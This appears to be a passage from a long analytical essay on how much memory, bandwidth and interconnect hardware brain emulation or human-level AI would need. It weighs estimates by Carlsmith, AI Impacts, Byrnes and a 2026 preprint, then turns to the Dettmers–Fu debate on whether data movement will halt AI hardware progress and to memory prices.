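This is almost the same calculation as Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses. But Carlsmith compares the result with the speed of arithmetic units, while AI Impacts compares it with the much lower speed at which a machine can follow scattered links.

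Some of AI Impacts' assumptions have little effect on its estimate. The largest benchmark graphs had about 2×10^12 nodes with 32 links each, or 3.5×10^13 edges, and the brain has five to nine times as many edges. AI Impacts expects the work per edge to grow with the logarithm of the number of edges, so the brain's larger size would add only about 7% to the work per edge. A spike might also carry more information than one of the benchmark's messages, since its exact timing can matter, but one of the people who made the estimate expected this to change the result by less than a factor of two.

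How often the synapses are active matters more. AI Impacts uses the average firing rate of neurons because nobody has measured the average rate for synapses. If neurons with many synapses fire less often than others, the true rate for synapses is lower.

The brain's TEPS score probably overstates the traffic between chips, because TEPS counts every delivery equally, whether it crosses the room or stays within one chip's memory. In a random graph, the next node could be anywhere in the machine, but brains have many short connections, so a computer could keep neurons that often signal to each other on the same chip. It could also send one message to a chip and let that chip pass the spike on to all the synapses it holds.

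Carlsmith reports an attempt to convert the brain's TEPS into FLOP/s. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500–600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and multiplying the brain's TEPS by this ratio gives 10^16–3×10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in those machines. If they had doubled the arithmetic speed without changing the networks, the estimate for the brain would have doubled. Because arithmetic has improved faster than communication, the same method would tend to give a higher estimate with newer machines.

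Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, roughly estimated that the brain's capacity for communication is no better than that of a V100, a GPU that does about 10^14 FLOP/s. If the brain and the V100 have a similar balance between communication and computation, the brain does no more than about 10^14 FLOP/s. This is at least a hundred times lower than the estimate from TEPS, although both are based on communication. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

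### Counting bytes

Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses and a computer stores the strength of each one in a byte. The table shows how many example chips it would take to supply each resource if the others were unlimited.

| How the program works | Chips for storage | Chips for memory bandwidth | Chips for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, once a second on average | 500 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
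| Updates every synapse 100 times a second | 500 | 1,250 | 5 |
| Does the same with a dense matrix, in which 90% of the entries are zeros | 5,000 | 12,500 | 50 |

In the first case, the chips have to read 10^14 bytes a second and do two operations for each byte. Storing the synapses takes 500 chips, but this work would use only 2.5% of their memory bandwidth and 0.01% of their arithmetic capacity. If the chips could read scattered bytes at full speed, they could run the model 40 times as fast as the brain.

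A program that updates every synapse 100 times a second does 100 times as much work, most of it on synapses where nothing has happened. Memory bandwidth is then the largest requirement, and writing the results back to memory would double the bandwidth needed. Engineers might still choose this method because GPUs are much better at regular work than at following individual spikes.

GPUs reach their peak speed only when they multiply dense matrices, so to run at that speed, a program has to store a zero wherever two neurons are not connected. According to a reply to Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, at least nine in ten entries would be zeros even within small regions of the cortex.

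In all three cases, supplying the bandwidth takes 250 times as many chips as doing the arithmetic, as it does when a language model writes for one user. Batching can help in the same way. If 250 copies of the brain model shared one set of synapses, the 1,250 chips in the second case could run them all, which is five chips per copy before counting the memory traffic for each copy's own neurons. *Brain efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly estimates that about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 instances of one shared brain-sized network.

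But the copies could not learn separately, because each would then need its own synapses. Batching also helps much less if the program reads synapses only when spikes arrive. A neuron that fires once a second is active in only one millisecond out of a thousand, so two copies rarely need to read the same synapse at once.

### What irregular access and slow links add

The 500 chips hold only the strengths of the synapses. A sparse network also needs a record of where each connection leads. Identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, or about five bytes, so these records would take up five times as much memory as the strengths, and the model would need 3,000 chips in total.

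Reading active synapses with their records would take the bandwidth of 75 chips if memory worked at full speed. But memory delivers data in blocks, and most of a block is wasted when the program uses only a few bytes of it. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint on the hardware needed to emulate a brain, puts the useful share at 1–10% for scattered reads on GPUs. That raises the requirement to between 750 and 7,500 chips. The chips that hold the model already have enough bandwidth for the lower figure but not the higher one.

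The links between chips would also carry heavy traffic. With 10^14 synapses and 10^11 neurons, the average neuron has 1,000 synapses, so its spikes have to reach at most 1,000 of the 3,000 chips. If each message takes five bytes and each neuron fires once a second, a chip receives at most about 170 GB a second. That would exceed the capacity of a 50 GB/s link but not a 600 GB/s link. Keeping connected neurons on the same chip would reduce the traffic.

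A real simulation fell much further short of its hardware's limits. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. The simple model neurons added up their inputs and fired at a threshold, and the simulation advanced in one-millisecond steps. With neurons firing at an average of 7 spikes a second, each second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate. The GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, or 4.7 bytes per synapse, and that memory limited how many neurons they could hold.

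Each GPU had 16 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about a terabyte a second. Reading all of that memory once at each of the 1,000 steps would have taken about 16 seconds in total, and reading just five bytes for each active synapse would have taken about 0.12 seconds. The simulation took longer than either, so raw memory bandwidth did not limit its speed.

Arithmetic didn't limit the simulation's speed, since even the GPUs' busiest calculations ran at less than 2% of peak speed. The nodes exchanged data at about 0.8 GB a second over links rated at 25 GB a second. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to scattered memory access and the uneven structure of the brain. Some regions in their model had up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others, and each step had to wait for the slowest GPU. Raising the firing rate more than fourfold, to 30 spikes a second, increased the running time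 from 65 to only 119 seconds, so much of the original time must have gone on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes.

Lu and colleagues also simulated an artificial brain in which each small region connected to only two others. It ran much faster than the realistic one, although both had the same number of neurons and inputs per neuron. This supports their view that communication was a major problem, but the links were lightly used, which suggests that delays and uneven traffic mattered more than raw bandwidth.

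Together, these GPUs had as much bandwidth as about 1,750 example chips. At the same efficiency, the same program would need more than 100,000 example chips to keep up with a real brain. Better software might need far fewer. But adding chips might not be enough, because each step would still have to wait for its messages.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that emulating a human brain would take a large cluster but would be within the capabilities of Colossus, the machine xAI uses to train its models. It also warns that the links between chips can be a bottleneck even when the chips have enough memory.

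### How much does a brain store?

One byte can represent 256 different strengths, which is probably more than a synapse needs. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues estimated the precision of synapses by comparing pairs that join the same axon to the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair have had the same history of activity, and they were almost the same size. The researchers concluded from the small differences that synapses have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, which take about 4.7 bits to record. At that precision, storing the strengths of 10^14 synapses would take about 290 example chips instead of 500, not counting the records of where the synapses lead.

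Byrnes thinks this way of counting is wrong by a factor of thousands. He originally estimated that an adult brain holds no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 10 GB, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with a single RTX 4090 GPU could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

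He estimates the brain's memory by comparing people with GPT-3. He guesses that the model would compress to 100 GB, and that it knows about 100 times as much as any person about things like vocabulary, celebrities and insects. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up 1 GB. He thinks it occupies at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex should hold about 10 GB. As a check, he points out that this equals permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years.

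A brain could have far more synapses than bits of stored information, because a synapse calculates as well as stores. If a thousand calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex processes a different part of the view and has to learn separately how to detect edges. A computer can store one edge detector and apply it to the whole image.

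One reply to Byrnes objects that each parallel unit of a GPU would need its own copy of the detector. But a chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many inputs, as it does when serving a batch of users, so sharing the detector saves both storage and bandwidth.

Another commenter objects that the comparison with GPT-3 comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it depends on the assumption that a language model from 2022 already stores everything needed for human-level language. Byrnes revised the estimate in 2024 after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He now prefers an upper limit of 100 GB but still stands by his probabilities. A brain at that limit would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory, but it would fill half the memory of another example chip.

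The most serious objection is that compact storage can make a program slower. For instance, a three-dimensional scene can be stored in a small neural network, but the computer has to use every weight to find the colour of a single point. A large table takes more space but gives the answer after a few lookups. The brain may have so many synapses because it uses something like the table. In that case, squeezing its knowledge into 10 GB could greatly increase the computation needed to use it.

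Byrnes replies that GPT-3 doesn't seem to need more computation than the brain. He estimates that one forward and backward pass takes 3×10^11 operations, and that the corresponding tenth of the cortex does about ten times as many in the 0.3 seconds of a typical thought. His critic, using a lower figure for the brain and a higher one for GPT-3, gets roughly equal numbers. Neither calculation settles much, because nobody knows how many passes through GPT-3 are equivalent to one thought.

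The same critic argues that a single RTX 4090 would be too slow even if Byrnes were right about how much arithmetic is needed. Byrnes allows 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the GPU's peak. But a model with 10^14 synapses that does one operation for each byte it reads would need 10^14 bytes a second. The GPU's memory delivers 10^12, so the model would need about 100 GPUs. This objection assumes that the program keeps all the synapses, which Byrnes denies.

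A commenter who works on chips for running neural networks also finds that memory, not arithmetic, determines how many chips are needed. He assumes 68 trillion synapses, each updated 1,000 times a second and stored in one byte. He estimates that the arithmetic would need 17 H100s, but storage would raise the total to about 960 GPUs.

Learning may need more memory than running a trained system. In his later notes, Byrnes suggests that the cortex keeps track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. A trained machine could drop most of these, but one that keeps learning might have to keep them. Developers already do something similar when they train a large network and then compress it, which often gives better results than training a small one. The number of chips needed may therefore depend on whether the machine has to keep learning, as well as on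 how much it knows.

### Is 10^15 bytes a second a barrier?

*The Dimensionality Gap*, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, argues that GPUs are the wrong kind of machine for emulating a brain. It describes three "architectural incompatibilities" that it says better manufacturing can only slowly reduce.

The memory bandwidth barrier is the easiest to check. The preprint multiplies 86 billion neurons by one spike a second, 7,000 synapses per neuron and 8 bytes per synapse to get 4.8×10^15 bytes a second, about 1,400 times the bandwidth of an H100. At a tenth of that firing rate, the brain would still need 140 times the bandwidth of an H100, a gap that would take 20 to 30 years of memory improvements to close, by the preprint's estimate.

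Matching the brain at the higher firing rate would take about 600 of the example chips, which have a combined bandwidth of 4.8×10^15 bytes a second. The lower firing rate would take about 60. Scattered reads could raise these numbers 10 to 100 times, so the higher firing rate might take 6,000 to 60,000 chips. Developers already train models on clusters of that size. The calculation uses 6×10^14 synapses, although the preprint gives the number as 10^14 elsewhere. With 10^14, the required bandwidth and number of chips would both be a sixth as large.

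The communication barrier is based on a real geometric effect. As the number of units N grows, a flat chip's room for links falls behind that of a solid block by a factor of N^(1/6), which is about 66 for 86 billion neurons. The preprint gives this factor as 660, multiplies it by 7,000 and treats the result as extra work for every neuron, though its derivation concerns the total traffic across the middle of the machine. Its abstract also states a different formula from the one it derives. Both formulas describe how traffic grows, and calculating an amount would require constants that the preprint doesn't supply. Engineers can also run cables between a cluster's chips in any direction, so a cluster isn't equivalent to a flat chip.

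The preprint's energy estimate contains another large error. It divides an H100's 700 watts by 10^13 operations a second and gets roughly 60 picojoules per operation. Byrnes quotes a figure of up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second for GPUs of that generation, which puts the energy per operation nearer 0.7 picojoules. The arithmetic for 10^14 operations a second would then use about 70 watts instead of 6 kilowatts.

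Moving the data would use far more power. The preprint cites 640 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip, so 10^14 fetches a second would use 64 kilowatts. This is over 3,000 times the brain's power, not counting what the chips use while they wait. The preprint's highest estimate for the whole system is 6 megawatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 64 kilowatts would cost about $6 an hour and 6 megawatts would cost $600 an hour, so energy would make an emulated brain expensive to run but not impossible.

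The preprint concedes much of this in its limitations section, which says that 10,000 to a million GPUs could emulate a brain by brute force but calls a cluster of that size impractical. That is a judgement about cost, and it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the gap is "structural, not quantitative". The case for building different hardware, with memory and processing close together, is that it could be far cheaper and more efficient.

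### Copying the brain and matching it

The preprint is about copying the brain's structure, and it says that systems such as language models may not need brain-like hardware. Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance. He compares this to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that a builder needs that many.

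As with imitating a neuron, making an exact copy can take far more computation than doing the same job. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing its behaviour almost perfectly took a 3-gigahertz PC, about a thousand times as fast. In the 1990s, less faithful programs ran the same games recognizably on 25-megahertz PCs, even if a few pixels were wrong.

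A simulation can also copy much of the brain's structure without matching its performance. Lu and colleagues based the connections between regions on brain scans, but they could not measure the strengths of trillions of individual synapses, so they drew them at random from distributions fitted to brain-imaging data. The simulated activity had a correlation of over 0.65 with a real brain's during a visual task. But random strengths can't contain what a person has learned, so this simulation could not answer a question about history.

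Language models have knowledge without the brain's structure. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion weights and fits on four of the example chips. If a tenth of the brain's 10^14 synapses hold the sort of knowledge that a language model has, as Byrnes supposes for the cortex, the brain still has about 15 of these synapses for each of DeepSeek-V3's weights.

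## Will the cost of moving data stop AI hardware from improving?

Memory and bandwidth usually limit a brain-sized model or a large language model more than arithmetic does, so the future cost of running one depends on how fast memory and links improve. In December 2025 Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to run large models with less memory, argued that AI hardware had almost stopped improving. Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*.

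### The argument that progress is nearly over

According to Dettmers, useful computation requires gathering information from far away and then transforming it locally into something new. In a language model, attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the fully connected layers transform it there.

Smaller transistors make local computation much more efficient but help much less with gathering data. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations a second, 2,500 times as many as the example chip, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough. His claim that the cost of moving data grows with the square of distance is too strong, but his argument depends only on wires improving more slowly than transistors, which they do.

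Dettmers says that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that manufacturers have since added features whose gains quickly run out. These include circuits for multiplying small matrices, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made of stacked memory chips, and number formats with fewer bits, first 16, then 8, then 4. A chip that goes from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can read four times as many numbers per second from the same memory. Going from 4 bits to 1 would be the last fourfold gain of this kind, and Dettmers thinks researchers have already found the best formats.

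Dettmers also holds that steady improvement in AI needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose that each noticeable improvement takes ten times as much arithmetic as the one before. If arithmetic becomes ten times cheaper each time, every improvement costs the same. If the price doesn't fall, a developer who spends $1 billion on one model has to spend $10 billion on the next, then $100 billion, then $1 trillion. He concluded that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He still expected better HBM, cheaper packaging and improvements in how whole racks of chips work together, but thought the rack-level improvements would run out in 2026 or 2027.

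Hardware is only part of his case against AGI. His definition requires a machine to do physical work, and he thinks the data for training robots will stay too expensive. That would be an obstacle even if chips kept improving.

Dettmers made an earlier prediction of this kind as a doctoral student. Posting on a forum as tim_dettmers, he expected computing to reach its physical limits "within a couple of years", citing the size of atoms, the heat a chip can shed and the speed of light. These limits are real, but it is hard to predict when they will stop progress, because engineers can often improve a different part of the system.

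### How much of the idle arithmetic can software recover?

Fu's main reply is that chips can already do far more arithmetic than programs use. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarizes his essay, leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often reaches less than 10%. Fu argues that better software and training with 4-bit numbers could bring large gains on existing chips. Together AI sells computing for AI, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Fu is a vice president there and leads the team that writes its GPU programs.

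Better software could speed up a training run that uses 20% of a chip's peak by a factor of about four at most. A well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90% of an H100's peak, according to Patel and Singh, and a whole training run can hardly do better. The realistic ceiling is lower, because FlashAttention-2, an optimized program for attention, reaches about 35% on the same chip. Raising utilization from 20% to the 40% assumed in the earlier training examples would double the speed.

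Poor software causes some of the waste. AMD's MI300X has a listed peak of 1,307 trillion operations a second on two-byte numbers, higher than the H100's, but in independent tests it reached only about 620 trillion, fewer than the H100 did. Patel and Singh blame AMD's less mature software. In other cases the arithmetic units wait for data from other chips, which is a particular risk for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4.

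Low utilization is a much poorer guide to how much software could gain in inference. In the earlier example of one chip serving as many users as fit in its memory, arithmetic on the weights uses about 12% of the chip's peak with 10,000-token contexts and about 1% with 100,000-token contexts. The memory is already running at full speed in both cases, so software can use the idle arithmetic units only by fetching fewer bytes per token, for instance with latent attention or speculative decoding.

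The share of memory bandwidth in use is a better measure of how much faster decode could run. In Chen's test of single-user decode, the H100 reached only 27% of the speed its bandwidth allowed, so better software might have made it up to 3.7 times as fast. Some serving systems run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so that long prompts don't hold up other users' answers. Patel and Singh cite two such systems that greatly increased the output of each GPU.

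Utilization can also fall because a new chip adds arithmetic capacity that a program can't use. NVIDIA's Rubin does one-byte arithmetic 3.9 times as fast as the B200 but reads its memory only 2.4 times as fast. A program limited by memory would run 2.4 times as fast on Rubin, but its utilization would fall by almost 40%. Better software couldn't easily put the idle capacity to use.

Still, the industry does seem to be leaving less of its chips' arithmetic capacity idle. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Their capacity for one-byte arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. This gain could come from better software or from newer machines with faster memory and links.

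But utilization can't exceed 100%, so a training program that has gone from 20% to 80% can become at most 25% faster by raising it further. Fu's reply therefore better supports the claim that progress can continue for several more years than the claim that data movement doesn't matter.

### Which parts of a chip have improved?

The table compares four generations of NVIDIA accelerators, from the A100 of 2020 to Rubin, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2026. Most of the figures for the older chips come from Patel and Singh. Rubin's speeds come from NVIDIA's current specifications. Its power figure comes from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet and applies to one particular system. The arithmetic speeds are for dense matrices. Manufacturers often advertise higher speeds that require many of the weights to be zero.

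| Chip | Two-byte arithmetic (10^15 FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (10^12 bytes/s) | Links to other chips (10^12 bytes/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 400 |
| H100 | 0.99 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 700 |
| B200 | 2.25 | 8 | 1.8 | 1,000 |
| Rubin | 4 | 19.2 | 3 | 1,800 |
| Rubin compared with A100 | 13 times | 9.6 times | 5 times | 4.5 times |

Memory bandwidth used to fall behind arithmetic speed much faster than it does now. Ma and Patterson report that NVIDIA's GPUs became 80 times as fast at eight-byte arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Since the A100, memory bandwidth has nearly kept pace with two-byte arithmetic, because each stack of HBM has become more than four times as fast and NVIDIA has gone from five stacks per GPU to eight. Links between chips have improved much less.

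The gap is wider for smaller numbers. Rubin does 35×10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers, 112 times the A100's speed on two-byte (16-bit) numbers. Faster two-byte arithmetic contributed a factor of 13, and switching to 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of almost nine. Rubin's memory can deliver about 38 times as many numbers a second as the A100's, because it is 9.6 times faster and each number is a quarter of the size.

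Dettmers is therefore right that much of the recent progress came from features that can't be repeated indefinitely. But he counts HBM as one of them, and HBM has kept improving. Ma and Patterson list six generations of HBM, and a stack of the latest delivers 16 times as many bytes per second as one from 2013.

Arithmetic speed also grew faster than memory bandwidth in other companies' chips. Google's current TPU, Ironwood, does two-byte arithmetic five times as fast as the TPU v5p and has 2.7 times the memory bandwidth. Amazon's Trainium3, which began shipping in December 2025, does one-byte arithmetic 1.9 times as fast as Trainium2 and has 1.7 times the memory bandwidth.

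Rubin also fell short of its targets for data movement. In June, NVIDIA's preliminary figures were 22×10^12 bytes a second for memory and 3.6×10^12 for links. The current figures are 13% and 17% lower, while those for arithmetic haven't changed. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, had reported that NVIDIA asked for memory much faster than the standard and that suppliers were struggling to make it. The lower memory bandwidth raises Rubin's break-even point for one-byte numbers from about 795 to about 910 operations per byte.

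The price of a chip matters as much as its speed. At the midpoints of Patel and Singh's price ranges, a dollar spent on a B200 buys about 2.6 times as much two-byte arithmetic as a dollar spent on an A100, but only about 1.4 times as much memory bandwidth. The H100 provided about a quarter less bandwidth per dollar than the A100. These prices are rough and change quickly.

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. An older Epoch AI study, summarized on Longterm Wiki, found a doubling time of 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Both estimates conflict with the claim that GPU performance per dollar stopped improving around 2018, although part of the gain may come from using numbers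 stored in fewer bits. At the more recent rate, a fourfold improvement from better software would equal about three and a half years of hardware progress.

### Memory supply and price

Chip designers already spend almost five times as much on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as on the dies that do the arithmetic. In *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Somala (2026) estimates that HBM rose from 52% to 63% of component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, across the chips that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon design. The arithmetic dies kept their share near 13%.

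HBM was becoming more expensive even before the current shortage. According to Ma and Patterson, its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. Over roughly the same period, the price of ordinary memory fell by about half.

Then the price of all kinds of memory jumped. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory and the one used in HBM, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Shipments grew only about 4%, which implies the average price rose about 4.5-fold. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that the price of a 36 GB stack of HBM4, the newest generation, may rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027. The eight stacks on a Rubin GPU would then cost about $10,400 instead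 of $4,800.

Manufacturers expect the shortage to last. Samsung has sold all the HBM4 it will make in 2027 and expects tight supplies into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix, which supplies NVIDIA, warns that the shortage could last through 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). Both companies benefit from such forecasts, because customers who worry about supply sign long-term contracts. But SK Hynix's shares fell by about half from their peak, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow.

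The shortage has physical and economic causes. Samsung says that future generations of HBM will need larger dies with more layers, which limits how much memory its factories can produce. Ma and Patterson say that the capacity of a single DRAM die used to quadruple every three to six years, but that the latest quadrupling will take more than ten. These are signs of the diminishing returns that Dettmers describes. But high prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, and SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025.

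Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has so far grown 4.1-fold a year, reaching 7×10^19 bytes a second. The bandwidth of a single NVIDIA GPU has risen by only about 46% a year since the A100, so most of this growth must have come from buying more chips. AI chips used over 90% of all HBM made in 2025, so little remains to divert from other uses. Further growth depends on manufacturers making more HBM or getting more bandwidth from each stack.

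Higher prices could absorb much of companies' planned spending. Kim's *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns* reports the brokerage's forecast that the largest cloud companies will invest $1.3 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. KB Securities expects memory to take 57% of that investment, up from 40%. If both forecasts are right, about 85% of the extra money will go to memory, and spending on everything else will rise by only about 15%. These forecasts may be too high, because KB Securities made them while recommending shares in memory companies.

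### Designs that move less data

Stacked memory could still improve. Current accelerators have HBM beside the processor, so data have to cross the processor's edge. Ma and Patterson suggest putting arithmetic units in the bottom layer of each memory stack. This would leave the bandwidth unchanged but use two to three times less power, because the data would travel a shorter distance. A custom stack with more vertical connections could also provide more bandwidth. Such a stack would be hard to cool, but its arithmetic units could run slowly to limit heat, since decode needs little arithmetic. NVIDIA has announced a custom form of HBM, with an Amazon chip group as its first partner, but memory makers still have to validate it.

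Flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, could add capacity. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a proposed flash stack would hold 512 GB, while an HBM4 stack that reads at the same speed holds 48 GB. Flash wears out when a computer writes to it often, and each read takes microseconds to begin, so it could store a model's weights but not its constantly changing KV cache. Reading the whole flash stack would take about a third of a second, so flash would suit mixture-of-experts models, which use a small fraction of their weights for each token.

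A different approach is to keep all the data on the same chip as the arithmetic units. On-chip memory is very fast, but a chip can't hold much of it. The table shows this trade-off for the Cerebras and Groq chips, using figures from Patel and Singh.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (10^12 bytes/s) | Time to read all of its memory | Chips needed for 100 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 | 15 milliseconds | 1 |
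| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 | 2.1 microseconds | 3 |
| Groq's first processor | 0.23 GB | 80 | 2.9 microseconds | 435 |

Groq showed that on-chip memory can make a language model write very quickly. A system of 576 of its chips gives each user about 300 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion weights, roughly ten times as many as an H100. The 576 chips hold only 132 GB in total, less than a single example chip. Even if they read all their memory one chip at a time, this would take only about 1.7 milliseconds per token. The system takes 3.3 milliseconds, so at least about half the time must be spent on something else, such as arithmetic or passing data between chips.

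NVIDIA agreed to license Groq's technology in December 2025, reportedly for about $20 billion, and hired Groq's founder and main engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the Groq 3 as one of three main computing chips in NVIDIA's new system, along with the Rubin GPU and an ordinary processor. So NVIDIA now sells on-chip memory to supplement HBM, not replace it.

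Cerebras avoids many of the links between chips by making one enormous chip. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but the WSE-3 takes up most of a wafer and has about 57 times the area of an H100. OpenAI has agreed to use 750 megawatts of these systems through 2028, in a contract worth over $10 billion. The contract is good evidence that wafer-scale chips are commercially useful for writing long answers quickly. But the WSE-3 holds only 44 GB of data, and Ma and Patterson note that both Cerebras and Groq eventually had to add external memory.

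In-memory computing puts small processors on the memory dies. Samsung and SK Hynix have built such devices, and Ma and Patterson estimate that the approach gives 5 to 10 times as much bandwidth per watt as standard memory. But each processor works with only 32–64 MB of data. The 10,000 by 10,000 matrix in the first worked example takes 100 MB, so even that would have to be split between several processors. Circuits made by a process designed for memory are also slower and use more power.

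Patel and Singh consider in-memory computing the most promising way to relieve the memory bottleneck in the near term. Ma and Patterson disagree for data centres, preferring to put processors and memory on separate dies placed close together. This gives only 2 to 5 times the standard bandwidth per watt but lets each processor work with 16–32 GB. Their argument is persuasive for large language models, because splitting a model into 50 MB pieces would replace many memory fetches with messages between processors.

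Neuromorphic chips copy more of the brain's design. Their memory is close to the units that use it, and the units typically send spikes only when there is something to signal. Spiking reduces communication when most units are silent, but standard language models multiply dense matrices, in which nearly every number matters. Patel and Singh conclude that neither neuromorphic chips nor photonic computing, which does arithmetic with light, is ready for the largest models.

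Optical links use light only to carry data, and they are already in service. Google connected its TPU v4 chips, in groups of 4,096, through optical switches that can change which chips are joined. Wccftech lists a network switch with built-in optics among the parts of NVIDIA's Rubin platform. Placing the optics beside the switch chip saves energy because electrical signals travel only a short distance before they are converted to light. Optical links can help large training runs and mixture-of-experts models, but they don't help with the memory fetches that limit decode on a single chip.

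### The prediction after a year

Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years ends between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to say it has failed, but developers kept scaling up during 2026. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The size of the cluster is more informative than Huang's judgement about AGI, which is weak evidence because he sells these chips.

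Fu had predicted this in December 2025, when he argued that existing models were a "lagging indicator" because developers had trained them on older hardware. Clusters of 100,000 of the latest chips had yet to make a difference. Astra is the kind of model he was waiting for, and Rubin chips were already shipping a few months after its release. If the delay is the same, Rubin will not affect new models until around the end of Dettmers's period or later.

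Rubin is a substantial improvement, but much of it comes from using more electricity. It has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 and 1.8 times the two-byte arithmetic, but at 1,800 watts it also uses 1.8 times the power. Two-byte arithmetic per watt therefore hasn't improved, while bandwidth per watt is up by a third and one-byte arithmetic per watt has roughly doubled. Tom's Hardware reports an unconfirmed claim that NVIDIA raised the power limit to 2,300 watts, which would remove nearly all of the gain in bandwidth per watt.

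NVIDIA claims much larger gains for complete systems. It says a rack of Rubin GPUs produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a rack of the previous generation, and can train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs. The tenfold gain probably applies when users need fast answers and the older system can serve only a few of them at once. One of NVIDIA's comparisons between smaller systems also compares Rubin's faster arithmetic for matrices with many zeros to the B200's ordinary arithmetic. Independent tests will give a better idea of the typical improvement.

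Epoch AI estimates that total arithmetic capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Spending must therefore grow roughly 1.7-fold a year, which means it has contributed slightly more than better chips have. This supports Dettmers's view that progress now depends on rapidly rising costs, but not his claim that GPUs have stopped improving.

The two men disagree less about what AI can already do. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers urged people to start using agents, and Fu said that agents had become useful even for writing GPU programs, which he considers some of the hardest software to write. If agents speed up this work, developers may use up the untapped performance of existing chips sooner. Further progress would then depend more heavily on new memory, new links and the money to buy them.

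## How does the answer change forecasts of human-level AI?

To turn a hardware estimate into a date, a forecaster has to know how much hardware human-level AI needs and how quickly it is getting cheaper. Suppose that it needs an amount Q of some resource, that a fixed budget buys R today, and that the same budget buys g times as much each year. The wait is then

ln(Q ÷ R) ÷ ln g years.

Moravec and Kurzweil made forecasts of this kind by comparing the arithmetic computers can do with the arithmetic needed to match the brain. For example, Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy says that a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 in 2020 and did up to 10^14 FLOP/s. At that price, the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thinks is probably enough to match the brain would have cost about $100,000. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as the older Epoch AI study found, the price falls tenfold in seven years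 and reaches $10,000 in about 2027. If matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his mechanistic range, the price reaches $10,000 in about 2041.

Both dates mark when someone could afford to run a human-level program, if one existed. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil recognized that having the hardware is different from having the program, and relied on further arguments to connect the two.

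### The price of brain-level communication

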